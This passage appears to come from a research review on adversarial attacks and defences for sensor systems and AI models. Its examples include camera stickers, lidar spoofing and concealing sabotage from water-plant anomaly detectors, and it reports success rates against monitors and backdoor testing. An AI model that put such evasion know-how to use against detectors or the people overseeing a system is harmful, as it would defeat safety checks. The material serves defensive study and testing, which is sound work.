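Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for between one and three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car like this has to fool the camera at every moment when it might recognise the sign, while an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist has to succeed only once.

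Suppose a camera has ten independent chances to recognise a stop sign, and a sticker defeats it on each with a probability of 0.9. A laboratory that averages over images would report a success rate of 90 per cent, but the car misses the sign only if the sticker works all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If a fake sign instead fools the camera one time in ten, the laboratory would report 10 per cent, but the car is fooled with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Averaging therefore makes the sticker look more effective than it is and the fake sign less effective. When Wang's team rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for the system's memory of earlier detections, some that had scored between 50 and 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

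Memory doesn't explain the results on the car-park roof, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack, while the only car defeated by any attack had it. Something else about the commercial systems must have stopped most of the stickers, and outsiders can't easily find out what because the software is closed. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so it is also unknown how the cars would have responded to attacks that use fake signs, which memory should make easier.

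### Lidar at 60 kilometres an hour

Lidar sensors measure distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the reflections. An attacker can fire a laser into the sensor to make it detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), this is hard in practice because the attacker has to aim precisely, match the timing of the sensor's scan and keep the beam on a target that is usually moving. Until recently, nobody had shown such an attack on a vehicle travelling faster than 5 kilometres an hour or from more than about 15 metres away.

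In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues set out to remove these obstacles. An ordinary camera with recognition software could not find a lidar at 10 metres, so they used an infrared camera, which picks up the lidar's own laser light, to steer a motorised mount carrying two lasers. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the equipment at up to 60 kilometres an hour, with a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The team began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away.

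The attack on one recent sensor made the detector miss the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At the speed it was travelling, a car needs about 20 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately. The attack was not noticeably less effective at higher speeds.

A second sensor had pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between pairs of pulses so that the lidar can recognise its own reflections. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks most spoofed pulses. An attacker can fire so rapidly that some pulses match the gap by chance, but this overheats the laser. Sato and colleagues avoided this by working out when the sensor would be scanning the pedestrian and firing only then. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres, but only 50 per cent of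 the time between 20 and 30 metres, the range that matters most for braking. The detector found the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at that range without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there.

The team also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, a widely used open-source system. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and ran into it while travelling at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, a limit the team set to avoid damaging the site. In another, it was travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, the fastest the team could test on that road, and stopped for a wall that did not exist. The team has therefore shown that the attack can blind a sensor at road speed and that a blinded vehicle can crash, but it has not shown a crash at road speed. The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the sensor.

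*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes what else has to go wrong before a hidden object leads to a collision. The lidar has to outweigh the vehicle's other sensors, and the attacker has to keep the object hidden almost continuously, close to a moving target, until the vehicle plans a path through it. A defender can interrupt the attack at any step. Sato's team thought the noisy pattern their lasers leave in the data would be easy to detect, and that a vehicle might avoid the worst accidents by slowing down when the pattern appears.

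Lidar spoofing was close to RAND's idea of an impractical attack until a university group made it work with a motor, a mirror and an infrared camera. Researchers have overcome other limits too. Some self-driving systems find their position by matching lidar scans to a map that they build as they go. Earlier attempts to mislead these systems often failed in city streets and buildings, where there is plenty to match. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, raised the success rate in such places by changing the shape and timing of the false points. They also built a defence that compares the lidar's position with one from the vehicle's motion sensors, and report that it accurately detects the new attack. Because attacks and defences both improve, testers have to keep updating their list of feasible attacks. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly notes that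 newer sensors have different weaknesses from older ones, not just fewer.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choice

A tester with a list of feasible attacks still has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Adversarial risk analysis, a method that the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, treats the attacker's choice as something uncertain to which the defender can assign probabilities. The defender thinks through what the attacker wants, can afford and believes about the system, and uses this to estimate how likely each attack is. The expected loss under a defence d is then

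E[L | d] = Σ P(a | d) × L(a, d)

where the sum runs over the possible attacks a. P(a | d) is the probability that the attacker chooses a when d is in place, and L(a, d) is the average loss if they do. Carlini and his co-authors take the maximum over permitted attacks. This formula takes an average, weighted by what the attacker is likely to do.

Suppose somebody attacks the three-meter grid once a year. They may jam a meter's radio link, which leaves the operator without a reading for a day and costs $20,000. Or they may falsify the first and third meters together, as in the report of 8, 2 and 10, and cause the operator to make a $200,000 mistake. The operator can afford either a backup link, which would make jamming harmless, or a tamper-proof first meter, which would make falsification nearly harmless, but not both. With a tamper-proof first meter, changes to the other two could shift x1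 by no more than about 0.3 units without setting off an alarm.

| Probability that the attacker falsifies | Expected loss, no defence | With backup link | With tamper-proof meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| 20% | $56,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 |

If the operator believes the first row, the backup link is the better buy, but if the second row is true, it leaves an expected loss two and a half times as large as the other defence would. The two defences are equally good when the probability of falsification is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. An operator who has never seen either attack has no good way to tell whether that probability is 5 per cent or 10 per cent.

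The defence can also change the probabilities, because some of the people who would have jammed will try something else once jamming achieves nothing. If the true probability of falsification was 5 per cent and one in ten would-be jammers turns to it, that probability rises to 14.5 per cent. The expected loss is then $29,000, the same as before the operator bought the link. This is why P depends on d in the formula, and why a count of past attacks is a poor guide to what attackers will do after a defence is installed.

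An operator concerned only with the worst case would choose the tamper-proof meter without estimating any probabilities, since it limits the loss from a single attack to $20,000. If falsification is as rare as 5 per cent, and attackers don't switch, that choice costs an extra $9,000 a year. Field tests can improve the estimates of L, for instance by showing that a patch stops working at 100 feet. They are much less useful for estimating P, which depends on the adversary's intentions.

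### What the US military asks of its testers

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thinks there is little evidence from the field either way. According to the summary of its *SABER* programme, researchers have usually tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA concludes that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", a more cautious reading than RAND's.

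SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model, with the tools and skills to attack military AI under operational conditions, and to give the department a way to continue the work. The summary doesn't include a schedule of exercises, baseline scores for attackers or defenders, or results. The intended targets are autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. Those vehicles may share sensors and vision models with decision-support systems, so some findings should apply to those systems too. But an exercise against an autonomous vehicle can't show whether an analyst would have noticed that something was wrong.

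*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Department of Defense's binding rules for two kinds of test for AI-enabled systems. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines whether it survives attack. The manual requires live-fire tests to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, along with other techniques for countering AI. Its definition of evasion includes spoofing. Testers must also consider the additional ways an attacker could exploit the data, the model and the sensors.

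Other provisions are weaker. Tests of the AI model itself "may" cover its performance under adversarial attack, so a programme could leave this out at that stage. The paragraph that makes evasion compulsory in live-fire tests doesn't specify how much the attacker should know, how long the red team should keep trying, or what result would count as a failure, so a static test with a few old attacks might satisfy it.

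The manual's requirements for people and data are stricter. Operational testers must evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and must use some test data that the developers have never seen. The test strategy must also take into account an assessment of mission risks, which is close to the realist view that testing should follow the likely threat.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for them mature. Until then, the manual covers a classifier that labels vehicles in drone video for an analyst, but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports for the same analyst.

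The department, now called the Department of War, had not revised the manual by July 2026, when its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it with its original date and no changes. A revision may be coming. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the congressional audit office GAO, recommended changes to weapon-testing policy, and by March 2026 officials planned to update the department-wide policies by the end of that year. The recommendations concern involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly and getting feedback from users, and do not mention adversarial attacks on AI.

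Two other documents cover testing during development, before a system reaches its users. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers nonbinding guidance on AI. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February 2026, prescribes procedures for testing against cyberattack, the route into a system that RAND's study left out.

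### Attacks missing from the list

A catalogue of feasible attacks contains only attacks the tester knows about. An adversary who finds a better one will keep it secret, and the more the defender relies on the catalogue, the more useful that secret is. For example, before Sato's team published its work on lidar, a tester could reasonably have left high-speed attacks off the list, and a hostile government with the same equipment would have kept such an attack secret.

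One reply is to base tests on intelligence about particular adversaries, including what equipment they have bought and what they have tried elsewhere. The Department of Defense's manual has a senior intelligence official oversee this kind of support to weapons programmes, and requires test strategies to name the measures that testers must recheck as the threat changes. Intelligence can add attacks that no academic has published, but only if someone has learned about them.

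Defenders can also test repeatedly and recover quickly. Zhang and colleagues draw on the history of radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. The advantage went to whichever side more quickly noticed that a device had stopped working, withdrew it and fielded a replacement. They estimate that developing a fix for an AI system would take days or weeks and installing it only hours. Since retraining a model against a known example is easy, an attack may work only until the defender discovers it.

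The RAND team acknowledges that this discovery is the weak point, describing the time needed to notice an attack as highly variable and dependent on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. An attack that hides something gives the defender nothing to notice. Neither does a falsification that leaves the residual at zero, and the operator may discover it only when the grid behaves in a way the estimate did not predict.

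Testers can make the catalogue less dependent on known tricks by listing what an attacker could reach without specifying the method of attack. For the three-meter monitor, they might decide that an intruder could plausibly alter two meters but not three, then let the red team search for the most damaging way to alter two. The RAND team did something similar when they gave their attacker full knowledge of the detectors but only a printed patch. Such a test will catch a secret method that uses the expected access, but will miss one that depends on access nobody thought possible, such as a laser that can follow a car from 110 metres away.

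## The case for relying on protected data and proven limits

Even though testers cannot list every method of attack, designers can limit what any of them would achieve. They can make some readings very hard to falsify and prove a limit on the harm an attacker could do through the rest. Supporters of this approach think operators should base most of their confidence on the design, while testers check whether its assumptions hold in the installed system. Control engineers have published such proofs since at least 2012, and the National Academies made a similar case for US Air Force systems in 2023.

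### Limiting access and watching the output

The committee behind that study noted that Air Force testers can't try every way of breaking into a model. If an adversary has planted a backdoor during training, there are far too many possible triggers to check. The committee therefore wanted to make attacks hard to carry out, with several layers of defence in case one fails.

Its first layer is access control. The committee recommended "zero trust", an approach to network security in which every user, device and program, even those already inside the network, has to keep proving its identity and gets only the access it needs. Sensors would have to authenticate themselves before the system accepted their readings. Dividing the network into segments confines an intruder to one part of it and keeps training data away from the operational system. This separation makes it harder to retrain a model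 quickly on data from the field, although the adversary may have falsified some of that data. In 2023 the Defense Department was applying zero trust only to its enterprise systems, and the committee wanted it on every Air Force system that contains AI.

The committee judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against a system with ordinary military protections. It offered no measurements to support this, and it acknowledged that an adversary could develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one.

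A later layer is the run-time monitor, a separate program that compares the model's output with preset limits and takes over if the output crosses them. The National Academies proposed testing a monitor by making the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and checking whether the monitor detects the failure. If engineers know that x1 in the three-meter network always lies between 0 and 6, for example, a tester can overwrite its estimate with 8 and check whether the alarm goes off, without working out how an attacker would produce that value.

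This monitor would not flag the false report of 4, 2 and 6, because 4 is an ordinary value. But it does reduce the largest possible error from five units to three, because an attacker who could previously shift x1 from 3 to 8 can now shift it only to 6.

### Choosing which meters to protect

An operator can go further by making some meters tamper-proof. The choice of meters matters, as the three-meter example shows. If the operator protects only the sum meter, an attacker can report 4, 1 and 5. These readings agree, so the residual stays at zero even though the estimates of x1 and x2 are both wrong.

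| Protected meters | Example of a false report with zero residual | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum meter | 4, 1, 5 | x1 and x2 wrong, total right |
| First meter | 3, 3, 6 | x2 wrong, x1 right |
| Second and third meters | None | x1 wrong by at most 0.58 |

With the second and third meters protected, the attacker can change only the first, and every change raises the residual. Small gaps still don't trigger the alarm, so the attacker can cause the error of up to 0.58 units found earlier. The operator could eliminate this error by ignoring the first meter and subtracting 2 from 5, but would then have nothing to check the two protected meters against.

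In the original attack, a falsification leaves the residual unchanged if it has the form Hc, and an attacker can use it only if it requires no change to any protected meter. If P contains the rows of H for the protected meters, the attacker needs a nonzero c for which Pc = 0. No such c exists if the protected meters alone determine every unknown. To rule out such attacks, a grid therefore needs at least as many protected meters as it has unknowns. On the 300-bus test grid that Liu and colleagues attacked, that means about 300 of the 1,122 meters.

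### How many false sensors can a system survive?

An operator may not know which sensors an attacker has reached but still be fairly sure that the number is small. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when that is enough. They borrowed the idea from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message even if some of its symbols arrive corrupted. With the symbols used earlier for the grid, their system is

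x(t+1) = Ax(t),  z(t) = Hx(t) + a(t)

where A describes how the unknowns change from one time step to the next and a(t) is the falsification. The false values can be of any size, but they affect at most q sensors, and these stay the same throughout.

The operator can correct any q false sensors exactly when the remaining readings would still determine the state after the removal of any 2q sensors. Suppose instead that two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. An attacker who controls q of those 2q sensors can make them match the wrong state, while the other q still match the right one. Each state is then consistent with the readings from all but q sensors, so the operator can't tell which state is the true one.

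Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. An attack escapes detection only if all the readings fit some other state, so detection requires only that the remaining readings still determine the state when any q sensors are removed. In *Secure State Estimation*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) derived the conditions for both detection and correction by counting how many sensors would read differently in two different states.

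Any two of the three meters are enough to calculate x1 and x2, so the operator can detect one false meter. One meter alone is not enough, so the operator can't correct the false reading. This is why the report of 4, 2 and 5 sets off the alarm but doesn't show which meter is false. The true values of x1 and x2 might be 3 and 2 with a false first meter, 4 and 1 with a false second, or 4 and 2 with a false third.

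A fourth meter that measures the difference between x1 and x2 would show which reading is false. It would read 1, and only the second, third and fourth readings would agree with one another, so the first must be false. The same meter would also reveal that the report of 4, 2 and 6 is false, because those readings require a difference of 2.

Repeated readings can sometimes substitute for extra meters. Fawzi and colleagues prove that in almost all linear systems, taking readings over as many time steps as there are unknowns is enough to correct for false sensors if fewer than half are false, but more readings don't help once half are. With this method, three meters could identify one false meter if the quantities change according to a known law. If the quantities stay constant, repeated readings add nothing.

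Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take an impractical amount of computation. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest a quicker method, which minimises the total size of the gaps between the readings and the estimate but can be less reliable. If an attacker changes the sum in the four-meter network from 5 to 7, the values 3 and 2 explain the readings with one false meter, whereas 4 and 3 require two. The gaps total two units in both cases, so the quicker method does not favour either.

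The 2012 proofs also assume an exact model and meters without random errors. Mishra and colleagues allow for random errors by running a separate estimator for every group of sensors that might be the honest ones. They accept a group if its readings stay consistent with that group's estimate over a long period. With high probability, the average error is then close to what the operator would get from the least informative group of honest sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make the false sensors useless by having them all report zero.

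This guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the model and the error statistics and has unlimited computing power, so it meets the standard Carlini and his co-authors set. The obstacle is the number of groups, which exceeds ten billion when ten of 50 sensors may be false.

### Proofs about the size of a change

Secure estimation tolerates changes of any size to a few sensors, while randomized smoothing tolerates changes to every input as long as the total change is small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into a smoothed one by adding random noise to the input many times, classifying each noisy copy and returning the most common answer.

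The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. With only two classes the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and the most common answer has a probability of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

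The proof considers the classifier for which a shift in the input would do the most damage. If the input moves by 0.5, this classifier still returns the original answer for 91 per cent of the noisy copies. The share drops to 63 per cent for a shift of 1 and to 50 per cent at 1.16, where the majority can change. Because the proof covers the worst classifier, it applies to any model, including a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody could prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

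Suppose a smoothed classifier labels the state of the three-meter network as safe or unsafe, with a radius of 1.16. Changing one reading by one unit cannot alter the label. The report of 4, 2 and 6 changes two readings by one unit each. The length of that change is about 1.41, which is larger than the radius, so the proof does not cover it.

The probabilities are estimates. A tester would need about 690 noisy copies, all given the same answer, to be 99.9 per cent confident that that answer's probability is at least 0.99. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On a standard collection of photographs in 2019, it gave the right label with a proven radius of at least 0.5 for 49 per cent of images, and with a radius of at least 3 for only 12 per cent. In 2023 the National Academies considered such methods promising, but thought they still worked only in rather restricted cases and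 often needed a lot of computation.

Even a correct certificate is easy to misread. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the radius is measured from the input the system received, which may already be false. If the operator knows that an attacker can't move the readings by as much as the radius, the label is the one the unaltered readings would have produced. Otherwise the operator can't rely on the label, because a false report can also have a large radius. Their example is a classifier that returns the same answer for every input with a probability of 0.75. All its answers would qualify for a certificate, though the classifier would be useless.

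Cullen and colleagues warn that such guarantees may amount to "security theater" if they persuade people to drop other protections. They also want operators to keep the radii confidential, because an attacker who can see them learns where not to search.

### Estimating risk without test data

In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) use only a model's training data to bound how often an attack on it would succeed. Their main example is a model that predicts a band of values instead of a single number. The engineer states how far an attacker could move each data point. A point is vulnerable if any move within that limit would take it outside the band, and the adversarial risk is the probability that a new point is vulnerable.

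Campi and colleagues estimate this risk from the training data, without setting some data aside as engineers normally would. They count the vulnerable training points and add those that only just fit inside the band, since these indicate how closely the model has fitted its training data. The risk is roughly this total divided by the number of training points. A formula gives upper and lower limits on the risk at whatever confidence level the engineer chooses.

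They applied this to data from NASA's repeated flights of a remotely piloted scale-model airliner into a stall. Their model predicted lift from two angles of flight, using 1,350 readings from 12 flights. They set the confidence at 99.99 per cent. For an ordinary band the count was 108, which put the risk between 4.8 and 12 per cent. They then trained a second model to allow for falsified data. Its band was 18 per cent wider, but the count fell to 14 and the upper limit on the risk fell to 2.93 per cent.

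As a check, the researchers treated the natural differences in four further flights as if an attacker had caused them. Rough estimates of the risk were 7.6 per cent for the first band and 1.4 per cent for the second, both within the limits. Because nobody had tried to deceive either model, the check tested the statistics more than the defence.

The proof assumes that training points are independent draws from the same distribution as the honest data in use, though nobody has to know what that distribution is. It also covers only models trained by convex optimisation, where the search cannot get stuck in a false low point, so it excludes ordinary neural networks. The risk is also an average over time, so if 2.93 per cent of moments are vulnerable, an attacker who can recognise them will wait for one.

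### When most of the sensors are false

In *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 sensors tracking a vehicle and let an attacker control up to 40 of them, a case that seems hopeless under the limit of half.

The case for protected data and proven limits begins with a weakness in anomaly detectors trained on genuine tracks. An attacker can replace the real track with another plausible one, for instance by shifting every position by the same distance, so that it contains nothing anomalous to detect. In a city the size of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the resulting error could be almost four kilometres.

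Fang and colleagues add a model that predicts an honest sensor's next reading from previously accepted readings. The first check rejects readings too far from the prediction, so an attacker who knows this will place all the false readings just inside the limit. A second check therefore counts the readings at each distance from the prediction and discards any surplus over what honest sensors usually produce. An attacker who knows both checks can still submit false readings wherever the count is below the usual level, starting where they do the most harm.

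The researchers worked out these worst attacks mathematically, so they could calculate the damage without searching for it. The figures below are for one level of sensor noise, with the error in units of 0.00001 on the paper's normalised scale.

| Defence | Error with no attack | Worst error with 40 of 50 sensors false |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 2.3 | 83.4 |
| Both checks, lenient setting | 4.2 | 44.7 |
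| Both checks, medium setting | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| Both checks, strict setting | 7.1 | 9.3 |

The strict setting cuts the worst error to about a ninth, but it also throws away genuine readings, which triples the error when nobody is attacking. Small errors can also build up. With the medium setting, an attacker who always pushed in the same direction more than tripled the error over 300,000 time steps, from 18.6 to 60.

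The method gets past the limit of half because it also uses earlier readings that it has accepted as genuine. It probably wouldn't help if the attacker controlled 40 sensors from the start and supplied most of that history too. The simulation also gave each sensor its own random error and gave the model clean training data.

### Authentic signals and independent sensors

Signal authentication lets a receiver check who produced a signal. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any signal without a valid code. In the water systems that Erba's team studied, this would stop an intruder on the network from inventing readings. If each message also carried the time, the intruder couldn't pass off old readings as current.

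Authentication helps less when a sensor measures the timing of a signal. Fang and colleagues describe an attacker who records a radar's pulse and plays it back after an extra delay. The pulse is genuine, so any code in it would still be valid. The radar calculates distance from a pulse's round-trip time, so an extra microsecond makes an aircraft seem about 150 metres further away. Similar attacks work on lidar, sonar and GPS. Some attackers can also disturb the instrument, for example by playing a sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency. The gyroscope then measures its motion incorrectly, and its own electronics sign the false reading.

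An attacker has to fool each independent sensor separately. If an attack on each of two sensors works one time in ten, and the two outcomes are unrelated, both will fail only one time in a hundred. But if one attempt in fifty disrupts something the sensors share, such as a clock, the chance of all the sensors failing together can't drop below one in fifty, however many more the operator connects to that clock. In the airliners Hunt described, one false satellite signal disrupted several instruments at once.

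Shared equipment also changes the number of falsified sensors to plan for in secure estimation. If the first and third meters send their readings through the same radio, an attacker who takes over the radio can falsify both, but the operator of the three-meter network can detect only one falsified meter. Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to attacks on a sensor and on its communication link, so engineers have to work out how many sensors an attacker could falsify through each link.

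### Attacks outside the proof

A real attacker can exceed the limits that a proof assumes. If every sensor reports a plausible journey by a vehicle that does not exist, the attack exceeds the limit on the number of false sensors and almost certainly the limit on the size of the change. A consistency check would not detect it either, because the readings all agree.

Authentication doesn't help against camouflage. Secure estimation offers no guarantee for military systems that combine video with written reports, because no matrix H links the two. Operators of these systems can still use access controls, separate sources and monitors.

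Supporters of proofs reply that their assumptions are explicit, so testers can examine them one at a time.

| Protection | Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof meters | An attacker can't alter their readings | Give a red team one of the meters for a week |
| Secure estimation | One intrusion reaches at most q sensors | Trace the shared radios and clocks, then take one over |
| Randomized smoothing | No falsification is longer than the radius | Measure the largest shift that spoofing equipment can cause |
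| Risk bound from training data | Honest data in use resemble the training data | Compare recent field data with the training data |
| Run-time monitor | The monitor recognises a harmful output | Overwrite the output with a harmful value |

These tasks are narrower than finding the most harmful falsification of any kind, and when a red team succeeds, the engineers also know which guarantee they have lost. But if the team fails to reach a second meter in a week, someone with a month might still manage it. The test again gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, though the bound now concerns access to equipment instead of a model's behaviour. A proof can also depend on assumptions nobody thought to list, such as that the software calculates the formula correctly.

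How much this helps depends on the installation. An inspector can open every cabinet in a small substation and follow every cable. That would be far harder with Maven and its 179 data sources.

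## How much knowledge an attacker needs: evidence from power grids and water plants

If an attacker needs detailed knowledge of a monitor to spoof it, keeping the design secret helps protect the operator, and a test that assumes a fully informed attacker will exaggerate the danger. Secrecy helps little if crude falsifications work, and in that case even a test with an uninformed attacker can expose serious faults. Researchers have compared informed and uninformed attackers on water systems and simulated power grids, and found that how much the knowledge mattered depended heavily on how many readings the attacker controlled.

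### A mistake about one meter

In the three-meter network, an attacker who knows that the third meter reads x1 + x2 can report 4, 2 and 6 without changing the residual. Suppose the attacker wrongly believes that it reads 0.5·x1 + x2. To make x1 look one unit larger, they raise the first reading by one and the third by a half, reporting 4, 2 and 5.5. The first two readings add up to 6, so the third is half a unit too low. This leaves a residual of 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The false report passes, and the estimate of x1 rises from 3 to 3.83.

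Out-of-date information could easily cause such a mistake. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small grid of three lines in a loop, where the flow on the first line equals the sum of the flows on the second and third. Halving the third line's reactance, the electrical property that limits how much power it carries, changes the rule so that the first line's flow equals the second's plus half the third's. An attacker who learned the rule before the change would make this mistake.

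In general, let Ĥ be the attacker's version of H. The attacker adds Ĥc to the readings, and the residual becomes

r + S(Ĥ − H)c

where r is the residual of the honest readings and S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW is the matrix that turns readings into residuals. If Ĥ equals H, the second term vanishes. Otherwise it grows with the attacker's error and with the size of the falsification. The table applies this to an attacker who can change the first and third meters by up to five units each.

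| What the attacker thinks the third meter reads | Largest change to the first reading without an alarm | Resulting error in x1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.5·x1 + x2 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 0.8·x1 + x2 | 4.33 | 4.04 |
| 0.9·x1 + x2 | 5 | 4.83 |
| x1 + x2 | 5 | 5 |

A roughly correct model is therefore almost as useful to an attacker as a perfect one, but the attacker doesn't know how wrong the model is. An attacker who believes the second row and tries to shift the first reading by five units leaves a residual of 1.44, which sets off the alarm.

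These figures ignore the meters' ordinary errors. If those have a standard deviation of a quarter of a unit, the falsification that produced 4, 2 and 5.5 sets off the alarm about one time in five, compared with about one in twenty for unaltered readings. Over ten readings, the attacker will cause at least one alarm 89 per cent of the time. Unaltered readings will also do so 37 per cent of the time, so an operator may well dismiss a single alarm.

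An attacker with no drawings can try to work out H from recorded readings. According to Li and colleagues, the trace this attack leaves is proportional to the size of the falsification and to the noise in the recordings, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings. The attacker in the example leaves a trace of 0.29 for each unit of change. To shift the first reading by five units unnoticed, they would have to cut this to 0.1, which would take about eight times as many recordings.

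### Hiding sabotage in a water system

Erba and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of informed and ignorant attackers. Their attacker has already interfered with the pumps or valves and wants to hide the effects from the detector. They used two datasets. The first, from a simulated water network with 43 sensors, covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The second, from a real test installation in Singapore with 82 sensors recorded every second, covers two weeks of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks.

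The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its designers set the alarm threshold at the reconstruction error that only 0.5 per cent of the training data exceeded. When the attacker made no attempt to conceal the attack, the detector's recall was 60 per cent on the simulated network and 68 per cent on the test installation.

The white-box attacker has a working copy of the detector and adjusts the readings under their control until the copy accepts them or the attempts run out. The black-box attacker trains their own autoencoder on recorded normal traffic and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal. The team compared both with a replay attacker, who resends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day.

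The team also varied the attacker's access. Some attackers could change every sensor, some only a few, and some only those connected to one of the small industrial computers that run the plant. The table gives the detector's recall in each case, and lower recall is better for the attacker.

| Attacker | Simulation, all 43 sensors | Simulation, one computer | Installation, all 82 sensors | Installation, four sensors | Installation, one computer |
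|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 36% | 7% | 44% | 64% |
| Black-box | 14% | 34% | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| White-box | 14% | 34% | 7% | 12% | 12% |

The paper's main result is that a white-box attacker who controlled only four of 82 sensors cut recall from 68 to 12 per cent. A black-box attacker with four sensors cut it to 27 per cent. The white-box attacker's four sensors were the ones that the same attack had changed most often when it was free to change all of them, and an intruder can't usually choose sensors that way. The result for a single computer is more realistic in this respect, and the white-box attacker still cut recall to 12 per cent.

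When the attacker controlled every sensor in the simulation, replaying recorded sensor data reduced recall to zero, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 14 per cent. The white-box search stopped before finding an attack as effective as replay. A fully informed attacker could also have replayed recordings, so 14 per cent is not the worst case.

Replay can make an attack easier to detect when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. With 25 of the 43 simulated sensors replayed, recall rose to 94 per cent. The finding that an attacker must control at least 95 per cent of the sensors for replay to work is less general than Erba and colleagues suggest. In the test installation, replay raised recall when the attacker controlled between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors, but lowered it with ten or fewer and with 70 or more. Even in the simulation, replaying only the sensors on one computer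 cut recall to 36 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that a partial replay will be detected.

The black-box attacker needed to see only a small part of the plant. When they could read and change only the sensors on one computer, recall was 39 per cent in the simulation and 45 per cent in the installation, a few points higher than when they could also read the rest. They also needed little recorded data. With control of every sensor and a random twentieth of the simulated year's normal data, they still brought recall down to 22 per cent on average.

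Keeping the type of detector secret would not have helped much, because the black-box attack imitates the plant's normal behaviour, which any detector of this kind has to accept. When the attacker controlled all 43 sensors, the same attack cut recall from 63 to 12 per cent on one detector and from 67 to 18 per cent on another that used a different kind of neural network.

In a short live trial at the installation, the detector detected four out of five unconcealed acts of interference, but none when the team used the white-box or black-box attack. The trial shows that the methods are fast enough for a running plant. However, both attackers could change every reading the detector used, so the trial provides little evidence about intruders with less access.

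### Readings that stay the same

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tried even simpler attacks. One held each sensor's reported value constant at its average, another reported random values with the same average and spread as the real data, and a third replayed recorded readings. An attacker can prepare all three in advance without knowing the plant's equations or the detector's threshold.

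They tested four detectors that other researchers had presented at leading security conferences. One compared the recent pattern of a single water-level sensor in a treatment plant with past ones. Another extracted rules from the normal data of the 43-sensor simulated network, such as which pump states and sensor changes occur together. A third predicted the next reading of one pressure sensor in that network and raised an alarm if its prediction errors began to drift. The fourth was a classifier that used data from three sensors in a simulated treatment plant.

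| Detector | Recall with no concealment | Constant values | Random values | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level monitor | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Extracted rules | 47% | under 1% | 49% | 1% |
| Pressure predictor | 28% | 0% | 31% | under 1% |
| Three-sensor classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

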